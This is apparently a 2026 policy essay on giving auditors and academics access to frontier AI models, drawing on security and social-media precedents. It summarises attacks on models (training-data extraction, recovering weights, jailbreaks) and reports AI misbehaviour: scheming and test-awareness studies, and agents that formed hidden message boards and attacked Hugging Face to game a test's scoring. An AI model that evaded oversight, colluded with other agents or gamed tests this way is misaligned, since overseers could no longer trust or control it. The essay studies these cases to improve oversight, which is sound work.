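| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No | No | Up to $1 million for a first violation, from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Yes, for an auditor | Only as part of an audit | Audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Six companies | Yes, for an auditor or evaluator | Only if a company hires them | None; auditors due by December 31, 2026 |
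| Paris Call | Ten companies and six countries | "Where appropriate" | Possibly | None, and no deadline |

Audit laws and pledges will mainly create work for commercial auditors. A developer that must pass an audit every year wants a firm that can promise staff, insurance and a report by a fixed date. Few professors can promise that, and doctoral students want to work on something new each year instead of rechecking the same controls. Funding already favors commercial firms. Anthropic's share of its plan with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, enough to pay for 200,000 of the $1,000 credits Anthropic offers researchers.

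Commercial auditors may still be the right people to check whether a company followed its own safety plan. That work is closer to accounting than to research, and the public benefits if someone does it every year. The accounting profession is already preparing for this market. Desai describes a new service from the profession's American body and the company AIUC that combines a standard review of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter.

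However, auditors need standards to check systems against, and the science for setting them is not ready. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of verifying and auditing puts "the cart before the horse". No settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies may have trained their models to do well on the available tests. Krywko likewise reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Without shared rules like those accountants use to check a company's books, an AI auditor has to rely on judgment or on the company's own standards.

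Universities are good at developing and testing those methods, and audit laws are most likely to help academics by creating demand for this work. An auditor whose method fails in public will want a better one, and may pay a university group to develop it. Developers that build secure ways for auditors to inspect a model could later open them to other researchers at little extra cost. Academics could also check the claims in published audit reports.

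These benefits aren't guaranteed. An audit contract can keep the methods and evidence confidential, leaving academics with nothing to build on. Audits could also make it harder for academics to get access, because a developer can tell them that someone has already checked its system. A new audit law should therefore raise the forecast for outside testing in general by much more than the forecast for university testing.

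A law written for academics could take much of its text from the EU's Code, which already has provisions on free access, published criteria, retaliation and delay. Legislators could then add a minimum number of university teams and a duty to explain each rejection. They may soon have a chance in the United States. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #197* that Dario Amodei had just set out five things that AI legislation should include, and the accord raises the possibility of a law. If Congress simply codified the accord, developers would be legally required to hire auditors but could keep refusing academics.

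## Precedents in computer security and social media

Two other groups of researchers have tried to get companies to open private systems to outside study. Security researchers wanted to look for flaws in software without being sued, and over about 20 years most of the largest companies came to accept their reports. Social scientists wanted data from platforms such as Facebook and Twitter, which voluntarily gave them access to a good deal of it but later withdrew much of that access.

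### From legal threats to rewards

*VDPCollect* (Decker and Hantke, 2026) traces rewards for finding bugs to 1983, when the software company Hunter & Ready offered a Volkswagen Beetle to anyone who could demonstrate a bug in its operating system. In 1995, Netscape offered cash for faults in its browser. Few companies followed at first, and researchers who reported flaws uninvited sometimes received legal threats.

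In April 2001, the recording industry warned Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, that he could face legal action if he presented a paper on defeating its digital watermarks. He withdrew the paper, then presented it that August after the industry backed down. In 2008, Boston's transit authority obtained a court order to stop three MIT students from describing flaws in its fare cards at a conference. A judge lifted the order ten days later, after the conference had ended.

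Researchers had some power of their own because they could publish what they found. According to Schneier, advocates of full disclosure argued 30 years ago that companies weren't fixing bugs and wouldn't unless someone exposed them. Coordinated disclosure was a compromise that gave companies time to fix bugs but set a deadline.

Google began paying for reports of security flaws in 2010, followed by Facebook in 2011 and Microsoft in 2013. In spring 2016, the US Defense Department ran a trial called Hack the Pentagon, which produced 138 valid reports. In September 2020, the federal cybersecurity agency ordered civilian agencies to publish policies for disclosing security flaws. Each agency had to promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers, and could ask them to delay publication only for a reasonable time.

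Copyright and criminal law changed more slowly. In October 2015, 17 years after Congress banned bypassing digital locks, the Librarian of Congress exempted good-faith security research from the ban. Most of the exemption took effect a year later. At first it covered only consumer devices, vehicles and some medical devices, and the researcher had to have acquired the device lawfully. A later rulemaking removed the limit on types of device. In 2022, 36 years after the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act passed, the Justice Department adopted a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research. These changes protected people who tested devices and systems they could already access, but didn't require any company to give researchers access.

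### How many companies promise not to sue

Rapid7 (2021) found that the share of Fortune 500 companies with a vulnerability disclosure program rose from 9% in January 2019 to nearly 20% in 2021. The very largest companies do better. Among the Fortune 100, 65% had a disclosure policy or a bug bounty and 30% had no clear way to receive a report, according to this week in security's *Dozens of America's largest companies have no simple way to report*. More popular websites are also more likely to have a listed program. Decker and Hantke matched 17.7% of the top 1,000 sites to one, but only 3.2% of the top 100,000.

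A policy may do little more than provide an address for reports. UnitedHealth's, for example, asks for reports but forbids penetration testing. *The disclose.io Maturity Model* grades companies on six levels, with separate levels for promising no legal action and for permitting testing. In June 2026, at least 20 of the Fortune 100 promised in their published policies not to sue researchers who followed the rules. The full number was probably about 30, roughly half the number that had a policy.

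Some of these promises go further than anything the AI developers offer for research on model behavior. Walmart says that if researchers follow its policy, it won't sue them or suspend their accounts, so its promise is both a legal and a technical safe harbor. Meta's bug bounty terms authorize testing under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, give up copyright claims over bypassing digital locks, and waive any conflicting terms of service. These terms include most of the clauses that Longpre and colleagues want from AI developers. Meta's lawyers evidently find them acceptable for research on security flaws in the products the bounty covers.

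Companies running these programs can also tell researchers from attackers by asking researchers to mark their traffic with a special header, a line of text sent with every request. About 40% of the programs on platforms that list such requirements do this. Of the programs that state a speed limit, 80% allow at least two requests a second. At that speed, a tester could send 30,000 single requests in just over four hours.

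Freedom to publish is much less secure. Cigna lets researchers publish after 90 days, but Coca-Cola and Procter & Gamble require written permission, and McKesson forbids disclosure to anyone outside the company. In a talk reported by Schneier, Kendra Albert argued that the legal agreements around disclosure now keep researchers from speaking while letting companies leave flaws unfixed. Researchers who sign such agreements give up the right to publish after a deadline, which made coordinated disclosure work. AI researchers could make the same mistake if they let companies block their papers in return for legal protection.

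### What made companies adopt the policies

Low cost helped bug bounties spread. Hack the Pentagon cost about $150,000, and the defense secretary at the time, Ash Carter, estimated that a conventional contract would have cost more than $1 million. The program also showed cautious companies that even the military could invite hackers to test its systems. Governments still encourage the practice. *Policy Pulse* reported in July 2026 that American, British, Dutch and Japanese agencies had jointly published advice on running a disclosure program, including safe harbor language.

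Attacks have less reliably led companies to accept reports of security flaws from outsiders. Home Depot, Charter and the drug distributor Cencora have all had major security incidents, yet *this week in security* found that none of them had opened a channel for such reports. Public demonstrations by researchers may have been more effective. In July 2015, two researchers took control of a moving Jeep over the internet, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The copyright exemption that October covered cars, and Fiat Chrysler started a bug bounty in 2016.

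Industry pledges have partly worked. In 2019, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, committed to having every signatory work toward a disclosure policy. When 100 signatories had one, a third of the group still did not, even though all of them had volunteered for a public commitment to security. That is a reason for caution about relying on AI developers' pledges.

Companies seem to have adopted disclosure programs faster under pressure from new laws. In *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities*, Neef, Schlunke and Hennig checked the 40 companies in Germany's main stock index in spring 2023 and again in January 2025, as two EU cybersecurity laws approached. The share with a disclosure program rose from 47.5% to 72.5%, or about 15 percentage points a year, compared with about 5 in the Fortune 500 between 2019 and 2021. The share with any channel for reports rose from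 50% to 92.5%, mostly because companies had added a small text file with a security contact.

The comparison is rough because the German companies were larger on average and already had more programs. Only eight companies answered the questionnaire. Six named better security as a reason, and two named legal compliance. Neef and colleagues couldn't rule out that their first round of letters had prompted some companies to act.

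Britain provides some further support. Since April 2024 it has required makers of connected consumer devices to publish a way to report security flaws. The IoT Security Foundation's *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025* (2026) examined popular device brands sold by a sample of 15 retailers. At three British retailers, all the manufacturers of these brands had a disclosure policy. The most likely explanation for all these figures is that low costs and good examples persuaded willing companies, and laws then required many of the rest to follow. But the laws mostly required companies to receive reports, which is much easier than letting outsiders examine a system.

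### What happened to voluntary data access

Social media companies had a worse early experience with academic researchers. In March 2018, the public learned that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an app built by an academic. Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty the next year over its handling of users' privacy. The platforms therefore had a real reason to be cautious about researchers, although this caution was also convenient for them.

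**Social Science One** was meant to provide a safe alternative. Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford announced it in April 2018. Facebook would supply data, foundations would pay for the research, and academics could publish without Facebook's approval. Disputes over privacy delayed the main dataset, which covered about 38 million shared web links, until February 2020, and some funders had withdrawn by then. In 2021, Facebook admitted that the data left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it couldn't detect. Researchers had been publishing results based on the faulty data for more than a year, and only Facebook could check it.

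**The NYU Ad Observatory**, a project at New York University, studied political advertising on Facebook without the company's help. Its researchers asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political ads Facebook showed them. Facebook demanded in October 2020 that they stop, and in August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut them off from its official research tools. The company said its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required this. An official at the commission replied that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research.

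CrowdTangle and Twitter's data interface lasted longer and served far more people. CrowdTangle, which Facebook bought in 2016, let researchers and journalists see which public posts were spreading. In 2021, Twitter opened a free academic track that gave researchers up to 10 million posts a month. Twitter ended free research access in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Twitter, by then owned by Elon Musk and soon renamed X, reportedly offered large-scale access starting at $42,000 a month. Meta replaced CrowdTangle with a library that academics can apply to use but most news organizations can't.

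In July 2023, X also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published critical research on the platform. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024. The case shows that a company's attitude to researchers can change quickly under a new owner.

### The 2020 election study

The most ambitious voluntary project was a joint study by Meta and outside academics of how Facebook and Instagram affected the 2020 US election. Its terms were good by the standards of such agreements. The academics took no money from Meta, registered their plans in advance and had the final say over the papers' content. Meta could object only on grounds such as privacy and legal obligations. The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023, almost three years after the project began.

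Meta's employees handled the raw data, however, and the academics specified analyses for them to run. Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison observed the work as the project's independent rapporteur. In *Science*, he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not recommend the arrangement as a model, calling it "independence by permission". Outsiders didn't know enough about Meta's systems to know what to ask for, and Meta had little incentive to tell them.

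A later dispute supported his concern. One experiment had found that replacing Facebook's algorithmic feed with a chronological one did not reduce political polarization. In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued in *Science* that Meta had temporarily changed the algorithm around the election to show less news from untrustworthy sources. The experiment may not have compared the chronological feed with Facebook's usual one. An AI developer could cause the same problem by changing a model's filters during a test, so a fixed version matters even to researchers with full control over their text.

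### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The EU responded to such failures by making access compulsory. Its Digital Services Act (2022) places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 gives researchers two routes to these companies' data.

The easier route covers data that is already public, and researchers apply directly to the platform. People at nonprofit organizations can also use this route, according to *Researchers' access to data*, a guide by the Romanian regulator ANCOM. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and ask only for what the research needs.

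The other route covers internal data, and only vetted researchers can use it. They must also belong to a research organization and, as HAKOM's *Verified Researchers and Data Access* notes, commit to publishing their results. The research has to concern systemic risks in the EU, such as illegal content or harm to minors, or the platform's measures against them. Vetting takes several steps:

1. The researcher applies through an online portal to a national regulator, either at home or in the country where the platform has its EU base. For many American companies this is Ireland.
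2. The regulator in the platform's country decides whether the researcher and the project meet the conditions.
3. If they do, the regulator sends the platform a formal request for the data.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would endanger security or trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides.

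Platforms must publish catalogs of the data they hold, but under the European Commission's detailed rules, researchers may also request data that isn't listed. The catalogs partly solve the problem Wagner described by giving outsiders a list to start from. Article 40 also comes closer to open eligibility than any AI developer's program, because a public authority applies published criteria.

Vetted access opened in October 2025, and results have been slow. Regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported the next day that no researcher had obtained access after almost seven months. Regulators may have approved some applications since then.

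In DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), one team describes applying for TikTok data on the day the portal opened. About 80 working days later, the Irish regulator rejected the application for failing five of the seven criteria, even though two team members had taken part in a European Research Council pilot on how the process should work. If people with that preparation fail most of the criteria, ordinary applicants will need a lot of help. The Commission says regulators are writing guidance.

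Enforcement has so far concerned public data. The Commission opened an investigation into X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025 for three breaches, including inadequate access for researchers. The Commission has also accepted commitments from the shopping site AliExpress, and in October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too difficult. A platform can therefore refuse access for about two years before it is fined. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual revenue, so later penalties could be much larger.

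Article 40 will soon apply to an AI developer, OpenAI. In August 2026, the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until the end of December to comply, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. If the regulator took 80 working days again, an academic who applied in early January could expect a decision around the end of April.

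A researcher applying for data under the EU's Digital Services Act might ask how often ChatGPT's filters intervene in conversations about self-harm, or what OpenAI found when it tested a new feature. Such questions suit university researchers, and the EU's code for AI models largely leaves them out. But the Act provides access to data, with no clear right to attack a model or inspect its weights. OpenAI might also argue that the Act covers only ChatGPT's search function. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, calls the search engine label odd and explains that the Act has no category for AI platforms.

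### Base rates

| Case | Voluntary or compelled | Time from demand to access | Did it last? | Who could publish what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright exemption for security research | Law | 17 years, 1998 to 2015 | Yes, with renewals | The researcher decides |
| Companies' disclosure policies | Mostly voluntary, later law in some countries | About 9 years from the Felten threat to Google's rewards, over 20 for most of the Fortune 100 | Yes, and still spreading | Often only after a delay or with the company's consent |
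| US agencies' disclosure policies | Compelled | About 4 years from the Pentagon trial | Yes | The researcher, after a reasonable delay |
| Social Science One | Voluntary | Nearly 2 years | Only in part, and with faulty data | Academics, without Facebook's approval |
| CrowdTangle | Voluntary | None, because the tool already existed | No, closed after 8 years | The user decides |
| Twitter's free academic access | Voluntary | Not clear | No, ended after 2 years | The researcher decides |
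| NYU Ad Observatory | Without permission | None | Facebook closed the accounts within a year | The researcher decides |
| 2020 election study | Voluntary | Almost 3 years to the first papers | No, a single project | Academics had the final say, after privacy and legal checks |
| Article 40, public data | Compelled | Under a year from the Act taking effect | Yes, but several platforms resisted | The researcher decides |
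| Article 40, internal data | Compelled | 3 years until applications opened, with no access by May 2026 | Too early to tell | Researchers must publish their results |

None of the four voluntary social media programs in the table still runs in its original form. This record somewhat overstates how often such programs end, because people are more likely to remember the ones that companies closed, and Meta's replacement for CrowdTangle still serves some academics. But even a more generous count would suggest that a company can withdraw voluntary access within a few years, usually when its owner or priorities change.

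Disclosure policies for software bugs probably lasted because companies can use the reports. A bug report lets a company fix the flaw before an attacker exploits it, whereas a finding that a social media platform harms teenagers brings bad publicity and may require expensive changes to the product. AI research produces both kinds of result. Developers will probably start by protecting people who report jailbreaks, which resemble software bugs. They have less reason to welcome studies of flattery, bias or bad medical advice, which are more like social media research.

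### Where AI models differ

Anyone can query a public model, which gives AI researchers an advantage over people who study platforms. Meta could end most research on the spread of posts by closing one tool, but a developer can't stop academics from querying its model without losing customers too, though it can close individual accounts. Longpre and colleagues point out that the leading models require an account and their answers aren't public, whereas many social media posts are. In this respect, developers have more control than the platforms did.

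The security exemption also fits closed AI models less well than it fits devices. A researcher can buy a car or a router and test it in a laboratory for years, but among AI models, this is possible only with open-weight ones. Testing a closed model is more like testing a company's website, where researchers have depended on the company's permission.

Findings from security research on generative AI may be dangerous. The main risk in sharing social media data is to users' privacy, and researchers can reduce it by removing names or adding statistical noise. Those methods don't make instructions for a weapon any safer. A patch usually ends the danger from a software flaw, but a jailbreak may keep working on several companies' models. Developers therefore have a better reason than Facebook had to vet people and delay some papers, though it applies to only a small part of the research.

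Percentages from the Fortune 100 are hard to apply to so few developers. Suppose each of five developers independently had a 30% chance of promising not to sue, about the rate in the Fortune 100. The chance that at least one would promise is 83%, but the chance that all five would is 0.2%. Developers don't decide independently, since they watch each other closely and several called for embedded evaluators within weeks of each other. Their policies will therefore probably change together after a long period with little change, rather than gradually as in the Fortune 500.

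AI models also change quickly compared with the time it takes to vet researchers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had replaced it twice by early November. The TikTok applicants waited almost four months to learn that their applications had failed. A process that slow could work for a platform whose basic design lasts for years, but an AI researcher could win approval to study a model that nobody uses anymore.

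## What happens after access is granted

Every kind of access, from $200 spent on an ordinary account to eleven weeks inside a developer, has let outside testers find faults. Developers have usually responded quickly when a fault had a narrow technical fix. Their response is harder to trace when a finding concerns how they train models or how fast they develop them. Readers have been able to check less of the evidence when testers had deeper access.

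### Findings from ordinary accounts

In 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities got ChatGPT to output its training data by asking it to repeat one word forever. After a while it stopped repeating the word and sometimes produced memorized passages, including people's contact details. For about $200, the team collected more than 10,000 distinct passages that matched text in several terabytes of web pages. The true number was probably higher, because OpenAI kept its training data secret and the team could confirm only passages that appeared in its own collection of web pages.

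The researchers told OpenAI about the attack in August and published 90 days later. By early December, ChatGPT was refusing the requests used in it and warning users that they might be breaking its rules. The refusals blocked the attack but left the memorized text in the model.

In 2024, a team that again included Carlini recovered part of a commercial model. At each step, a language model computes an internal list of *d* numbers and multiplies it by a large table of weights, *W*, to get a score for every word in its vocabulary. The scores from *n* prompts form a matrix *Q* = *WH*, where *H* holds the *n* internal lists. *Q* may have 50,000 rows, one for each word, but its rank (the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a combination of the others) can't exceed *d*. Once *n* is larger than *d*, the rank therefore reveals *d*, the width of the model. Factoring *Q* then gives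 *W*, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

OpenAI's API did not supply every score, so the team reconstructed the full set from many requests. Recovering *W* cost less than $20 for each of two small OpenAI models, and the team estimated a cost of less than $2,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI confirmed that the method worked, and both OpenAI and Google restricted the features it relied on. The restrictions also removed one way for honest testers to read a model's word probabilities. The team agreed to withhold the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so readers could not check it.

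Both teams included employees of Google DeepMind, so they are imperfect examples of academic testing. Ahmed Ahmed, A. Feder Cooper and two colleagues at Stanford provide a better example. In 2025 they tested four commercial models by giving each one the opening of a published book and repeatedly asking it to continue, using a jailbreak on those that refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word, Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.8%, Grok 3 70.3% and GPT-4.1 4%. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank the developers.

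The Stanford team also gave the companies 90 days, but the method still worked on some of the systems afterward. Memorization comes from training, so it is harder to remove than an API feature is to switch off. Copyright lawsuits also give companies a reason to say little about it. At first, anyone could have repeated the test, but Anthropic has since retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so nobody outside the company can now check the highest figure.

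Slightly deeper access led to a more surprising result. In early 2025, researchers at the nonprofit Truthful AI and several universities used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which was open to paying customers, to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a set of questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. When the researchers changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class, the effect disappeared. OpenAI's follow-up study linked the behavior to patterns inside the model and found that a little more training on good examples could largely reverse it.

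### Training a model not to scheme

Apollo Research worked much more closely with OpenAI on a 2025 study of scheming. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) describes a scheming AI as one that covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. OpenAI trained versions of its o3 and o4-mini models to reason about written rules against covert action before acting. The researchers then ran 26 evaluations that differed from the training, looking for behavior such as hiding or distorting information the user needed. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

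The researchers could also read the models' raw chains of thought, in which the models sometimes wrote that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered the reasoning to strengthen that belief, and more common when they weakened it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models getting better at recognizing tests.

The possible error is large. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, and misbehaves at a rate *r* when it doesn't. If it recognizes a share *a* of the tests, the measured rate is (1 − *a*)*r*. With *r* at 20%, raising *a* from 35% to 98% would reduce the measured rate from 13% to 0.4% without changing how the model behaves with real users. This is an extreme case with invented values of *a* and *r*, and the study does not suggest that awareness explains the whole fall, but a reader who saw only the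 two percentages could not rule that out.

This problem, called evaluation awareness, affects every tester. Gasser (2026) cites direct evidence in *AI's Measurement Trap* that leading models can detect that they are being tested and what the test is for. Apollo Research (2026) warned that a deceptive model could appear harmless during evaluations and behave differently after release, and argued that evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access, to address this. Apollo sells its expertise in such work, but its own study supports the argument, because a black-box tester would have seen the fall but not the reasoning that cast doubt on it. Studying records of real use is another partial remedy, because a model has less reason to suspect a test during real use.

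Outsiders could not run the specially trained models themselves. The experiment also didn't commit OpenAI to using the training in its products, so it is better evidence that the method can work than that OpenAI's customers are safer.

### METR's report on four developers

From mid-February to mid-March 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including raw chains of thought, for its Frontier Risk Report. The companies also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public report, which the companies had no right to approve as a whole.

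METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it very hard to stop. It expected this to change within months. No outsider could have reached that conclusion from public models, because it depended on the companies' internal safeguards and strongest models.

METR disclosed the limits of the arrangement. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. The companies had some interesting supporting details removed without any note in the text, because METR flagged only the redactions it thought mattered greatly to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims it considered hard to defend and not very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies, though a customer or regulator would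 want those comparisons when deciding which of the four to trust.

METR's summary mentions no changes that the companies made because of the findings. The most visible result is that METR plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026. If it does, readers can see whether the risks have grown as it predicted.

### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the three received about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They used roughly $400,000 in free API credits for the analysis, about 400 times the $1,000 maximum in OpenAI's credit program for safety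 researchers.

Researchers with access found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were communicating on a message board they had set up, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were taking a hacking test, and many had received impossible tasks by mistake. They seem to have attacked the company mainly to learn how the test was scored. Before the researchers had access, people believed that only one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

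Criticism from the investigators also improved the data. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and first supplied about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To estimate how much was still missing, METR took a random sample of 100 messages and checked whether its transcripts included the agents that had written them. It concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. A sample of 100 can support that claim but not a much stronger one, because even if METR had found the agents behind all 100 messages, the missing share could still be as high as about 3%.

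The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions about the incident. It left out whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned repairs were adequate. These questions matter most for preventing another attack. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to set up unauthorized message boards since at least May, which suggests that a study of the wider pattern would have found something.

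OpenAI also limited questions to the period from June 26 to July 13. Virtually all the transcripts came from July 7 or later, so the newspaper report of a one-week limit was close to accurate in practice. The investigators did not see the transcripts from July 13 to July 19, when the agents went on to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure.

Nobody could have read all the evidence in six days. One person reading 250 words a minute would need over 30 working years even if each transcript had only a million tokens, and most had many more. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. It missed data, invented differences between datasets and often accepted the attacking agents' view of what they were doing. METR could not rule out that it had lied. Future investigators would be sensible to analyze at least part of the evidence with another developer's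 model.

Readers also have to trust the selection of quotations. METR's private report had more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI let it publish only 30 verbatim. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked them as paraphrases.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis. The investigators could not question the model that had led the attack because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. METR had no permission to assess OpenAI's other repairs, so whether they were good enough remains the company's own judgment.

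### How fast Anthropic's research is moving

In its longest published investigation, METR examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

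METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

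The estimate depends heavily on how METR analyzed the data. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. The gap could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The index also consists of well-specified tasks, so it may be a poor guide to performance on messier work. News reports left out most of these caveats. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

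Internal access still mattered a great deal, because the unreleased models made it hard to believe that progress had jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and then continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could argue this. The result also surprised people at METR, which is some reassurance that they hadn't simply found what they expected.

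The same access showed how a company's public statement can differ from its private one. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's wording was defensible, since the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but a reader would have taken "not yet" to mean that the figure was further below two.

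According to Mowshowitz, the evidence Anthropic redacted included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. The chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions in late November. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the full report, because the missing information could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A professor who wants to check the evidence has little chance of seeing it if a parliamentary committee can't.

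### Where access disappoints

The cases suggest five ways in which access can produce less than it promised. Most leave some sign in what the evaluator publishes.

| Problem | Sign a reader can look for | Clearest case |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | The report answers what happened but not why, or whether it could happen again | Hugging Face investigation |
| Redacted evidence | The conclusions are firmer than the published evidence can support | Anthropic's research speed |
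| Models that notice tests | The reasoning mentions a test, or behavior worsens when the test looks more realistic | Apollo and OpenAI's scheming study |
| Dependence on the host | The evaluator avoids comparisons or explains that it softened its claims | METR's report on four developers |
| Findings nobody acts on | The developer gives no dated response, and the next report repeats the criticism | Anthropic's risk reports |

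Dependence on the host is the hardest to see from a single report. METR's website lists 15 evaluations of particular models. METR did the 12 on closed models in partnership with the developers, and the other three, on Chinese open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen, without company involvement. It could test closed models after their release without asking, as academics do, but it has rarely published such work. An evaluator that relies on invitations has reason to consider how its reports will be received. In the Hugging Face report, METR acknowledged worrying that it "might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in", and said this worry influenced its decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stood by its conclusions.

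It is hard to prove that a company has failed to act on a finding. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. Anthropic later gave METR eleven weeks to study the subject directly, which was a much better response than just revising the text. But in its August report, Anthropic still told the public less than its private figures justified, and METR thought that the mid-July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Four days after METR published this, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. The release didn't contradict METR, which agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but it shows that a launch can go ahead despite a warning from METR.

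Developers have changed their practices after outside testing when the remedy was clear. OpenAI, for example, began monitoring the reinforcement learning runs of its most capable models after a test by METR and Redwood Research. There is no comparable fix for research that is moving too fast, because a company that slowed down would lose its lead. Torchbearer Community, a group blog, argues that even trustworthy warnings matter only if someone has to act on them, and that no meaningful regulation yet requires this. Apollo Research likewise expects embedded evaluations to achieve little if their findings do not affect decisions. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends clear procedures for escalating problems and detailed public reports at least every quarter. Readers could then at least compare each report with the last and see when a company had not acted.

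### Is access evidence?

Brookings distinguishes access from evidence and asked how to make sure that the access that companies had promised would give useful results. The distinction is sound because evaluators can work in a developer's office without seeing the records that matter. They can also misread those records, or read them correctly but be unable to show anyone else why they are right.

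The Hugging Face investigation had all three problems to some degree. Its scope excluded the models' training, an unreliable AI did most of the reading, and OpenAI limited the quotations. The investigation still replaced a badly mistaken account of the attack with a much better one. METR's work at Anthropic also produced an estimate that public data could not have supported. These results are evidence against the stronger claim that access is mostly for show.

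Access to Anthropic gave METR strong evidence but gave everyone else weaker evidence, because readers had to rely on METR's judgment. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a sound evaluator reaches the right verdict 95% of the time. It is then 19 times as likely to endorse a true claim as a false one. Now suppose the evidence is secret, and a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the evaluator's judgment was no better than a coin toss. For that reader, the evaluator is right 86% of the time, and the ratio falls to about six. A redacted report is still worth reading, but a reader should change their mind much less than the evaluator did.

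By this standard, the academic studies did well. They addressed smaller questions, but other people could repeat the tests as long as the model was available, so nobody had to rely on the researchers' reputation. A Stanford group using ordinary accounts gave the public better evidence about memorized books than six people with company laptops could give about a finding they weren't allowed to explain. Universities should therefore value a fixed model version and the right to publish at least as highly as inside access.

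### Harm from outside access

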